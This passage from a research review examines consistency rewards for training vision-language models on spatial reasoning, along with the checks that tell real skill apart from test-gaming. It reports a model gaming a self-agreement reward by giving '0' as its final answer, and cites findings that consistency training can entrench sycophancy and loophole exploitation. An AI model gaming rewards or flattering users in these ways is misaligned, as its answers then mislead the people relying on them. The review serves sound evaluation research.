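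Training on labels works better than the consistency reward unless too many of the labels are wrong. In a longer run on all four tasks together, the model reached 83.8% with the consistency reward and 86.5% with correct labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, training on them gave 84.1%. Flipping 20% gave 82.6%, and flipping 40% gave 76.4%. The consistency reward therefore becomes the better choice when somewhere between 10% and 20% of the labels are flipped. Real labelling programs tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, which Uscidda and colleagues expect to do more damage than random flips.

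The results for counting are less convincing because they don't show that the model learned to count. The model had to count between two and five objects, and close answers earned partial credit. The score rose from 0.1% to 68.3%, compared with 68.8% for training on labels. The starting score is far below what guessing would earn, so the untrained model probably wasn't giving readable answers. A model that always answered "3" would score 71% if the four counts were equally common, and it would also earn the full consistency reward, since none of the changes affects the count.

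True/false accuracy is better evidence. About half the correct answers are "true", so a fixed answer would score only 50%.

### How agreement can lead to correct answers

A model that gets every scene right earns the same consistency reward as one that gets every scene backwards. With many replies, a model that puts the mug on the left 70% of the time in both versions earns about 0.4, wherever the mug is. Training then makes it answer "left" more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that, for a single question, training with a reward based on a majority vote drives the model towards its most likely answer, right or wrong.

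Accuracy can still improve because the model uses the same weights to answer every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared how majority-vote labels and correct labels changed the weights of language models that answered mathematics problems. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems. The researchers estimated that the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these, because the effect of the other problems outweighed that of each wrong label.

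This works when the errors are scattered. Flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random did not change the direction of training, but flipping the same share by a single rule based on reply length did.

Zhang found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a habit of treating the lower object in a picture as the closer one, which would be the spatial equivalent of a common rule. Answers based on this habit are consistent with each other, so a consistency reward could strengthen it. Uscidda and colleagues give one example of the opposite, in which the 7B model relied on height in the picture before training and answered correctly afterwards. A single example doesn't show which outcome is more common.

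In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training can also strengthen other stable faults. They gave language models bad habits, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, usually got worse, decreasing in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Exploiting loopholes in a task usually became less common. Africa and Mani suggest that training reinforces habits that persist when the wording changes and weakens those that don't. However, much of the improvement came from training models on their own output, even without selecting consistent answers.

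### SAGE

SAGE is the training method in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*. Unlike the previous method, it uses correct answers, and it looks for new kinds of change as training proceeds.

It starts by changing pictures and questions. A program can mirror a picture from left to right or top to bottom, rotate it by 180 degrees, invert its colours or turn it grey. It can also reorder the answer options, negate the question or paraphrase it.

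Each operation has three parts: a way to change the input, a one-to-one mapping from old answers to new ones, and a description of the questions it applies to. The operation is valid only if the mapping gives the correct new answer for every one of those questions. This rules out mirroring for questions about reading text, and changing the colours when the answer depends on colour. Negation works for clear yes/no questions but usually not for questions with four options, because "Which object is not on the left?" may have three correct answers.

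An earlier method shows why such rules matter. Wang and Ling (2025), in *SVQA-R1*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite questions and answers for mirrored photographs. GPT-4o often swapped "left" and "right" without working out the spatial relation, which produced contradictory question-answer pairs. Telling it to check the result made most of the pairs correct.

In SAGE, the model being trained also writes new operations as computer code. A separate program runs the code and rejects obvious mistakes, such as a left-to-right flip that leaves the answer "left" unchanged, but these checks can't prove that an operation is valid. Of 60 proposals from the trained model, 88% had a correct answer mapping and seven did not. SAGE looks for operations on which the model gets only one of the two versions right, and a wrong mapping can make two correct answers look like one right and one wrong. SAGE reduces this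 risk by prioritizing operations on which the model also gets both versions right in many pairs.

During training, the model receives a reward for each correct answer and a bonus when both answers in a pair are correct, so consistent wrong answers earn no bonus. Training on 10,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on 13 tests of video and spatial understanding from 43.8 to 52.9. Gains varied widely between tests. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 26.4% to 48.4% on MindCube, which asks about scenes seen from only a few viewpoints, but only from 82.9% to 86.7% on the more basic CV-Bench.

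The next table separates the effects of different parts of the training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last three columns give shares of question pairs.

| Training | Average score | Consistent | Both right | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 61.4% | 24.1% | 37.3% |
| Original questions only | 47.7 | 62.3% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Both versions, no bonus | 51.6 | 74.9% | 43.9% | 31.0% |
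| Both versions, bonus for any agreement | 49.4 | 81.1% | 38.4% | 42.7% |
| SAGE | 52.9 | 75.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on both versions of each question with correct answers. The consistency bonus added only 1.3 points to the average score, which could be chance because the results come mainly from single runs. The paper also proves that when accuracy is scored only as right or wrong and every reply has the required format, the training method's rescaling of rewards largely cancels the bonus.

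Rewarding a model for any agreement gave the highest consistency but also the most pairs that were consistent and wrong. Ranking the five models by consistency alone would put that model above SAGE, even though SAGE had both answers right more often. The comparison isn't exact, because that model trained on a fixed stream of pairs, while SAGE kept changing its operations.

Training on reversed examples doesn't always teach a model the relation. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) trained versions of CLIP, the encoder that scores how well a sentence matches a picture, with each picture's left/right opposite in the same batch. On photographs of real objects, these versions got 47.1% to 52.9% of left/right choices correct, no better than guessing. This shows that a developer can't assume the training worked. It doesn't contradict SAGE's results, because CLIP learns differently from the VLMs in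 the other studies.

### What training does to the test

Once a model has been trained on object swaps and mirrored photographs, passing tests that use them is weaker evidence that it locates objects correctly, because it may have learned some other way to make its answers consistent.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from text-only science questions. The researchers rewarded a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own replies. In two printed examples from late in training, the model worked out the correct result but gave "0" as its final answer, and it received the full reward because all its replies agreed.

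Reversed questions rule out that trick, but a model could still follow other rules, such as always putting the object whose name comes first in the alphabet on the left. It would say that the box is to the left of the mug in every photograph and never contradict itself when the question changed. The table shows what different tests would reveal about three such rules.

| Rule | Reworded questions | Mirrored photograph | Accuracy |
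|---|---|---|---|
| Put the alphabetically first object on the left | consistent | inconsistent | about 50% |
| Reverse left and right in every scene | consistent | consistent | 0% |
| Treat the lower object as closer | consistent | consistent | depends on the photographs |

The last rule is the hardest to detect because closer objects often do appear lower in ordinary photographs of rooms and roads. A model could learn the rule indoors and do well on driving scenes too, so the transfer that Uscidda and colleagues found is not enough to show that their model judges depth properly.

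Four kinds of check would help to distinguish better spatial judgement from practice at the test:

- accuracy on new photographs with known answers, including the share of pairs that are consistent but wrong
- a kind of rewording that the model never saw in training, such as negation for a model trained only on swaps
- pictures in which a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as scenes where the higher object is closer
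- the same questions with a blank picture, to see how well the model does without the scene

The unfamiliar rewordings should include reversals as well as paraphrases, because paraphrases alone can miss some failures. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked three VLMs about an object's colour in eight ways, and their answers matched those to the original wording 93.9% of the time on average. In a similar test about size, changing the question to "Which is smaller?" lowered agreement to between 48% and 54%, close to chance.

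Uscidda and colleagues checked accuracy on new photographs, on driving scenes and on tasks outside each model's training. They didn't report how often answers agreed before and after training, test a new kind of rewording, or use blank pictures. Their results are good evidence that the models gave more correct answers to questions of the same form, but don't show how the models would handle questions that use "not" or offer a choice between two named objects.

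The SAGE study ran more of these checks, including one on operations it had kept out of training. On those operations, consistency rose from 56.6% to 73.0%, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 22.3% to 43.1%. These gains were about as large as those on familiar operations, so the model didn't just memorise the changes it had practised. The paper doesn't name the unfamiliar operations, though, and the test would be much easier if they resembled the familiar ones. After training, the model still answered about 30% of the unfamiliar pairs consistently but wrongly.

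Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, also report both measures. Their 7B model, trained with rewards for accuracy and consistency, was either right twice or wrong twice in 73.4% of pairs. It was right twice in 66.8%, and so wrong twice in about 7%. They report that training on consistency alone also improved both measures. They tested the model on two other benchmarks as well.

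Some of their question pairs aren't strictly equivalent, though. One pair asks whether a batter has hit the ball and whether the ball is flying towards or away from the batter. A ball the batter missed can also be flying away. The benchmark would still count two correct answers as consistent, but the training reward compares the answers with each other and could treat them as a contradiction. Training on such pairs could therefore teach a model to change a correct answer.
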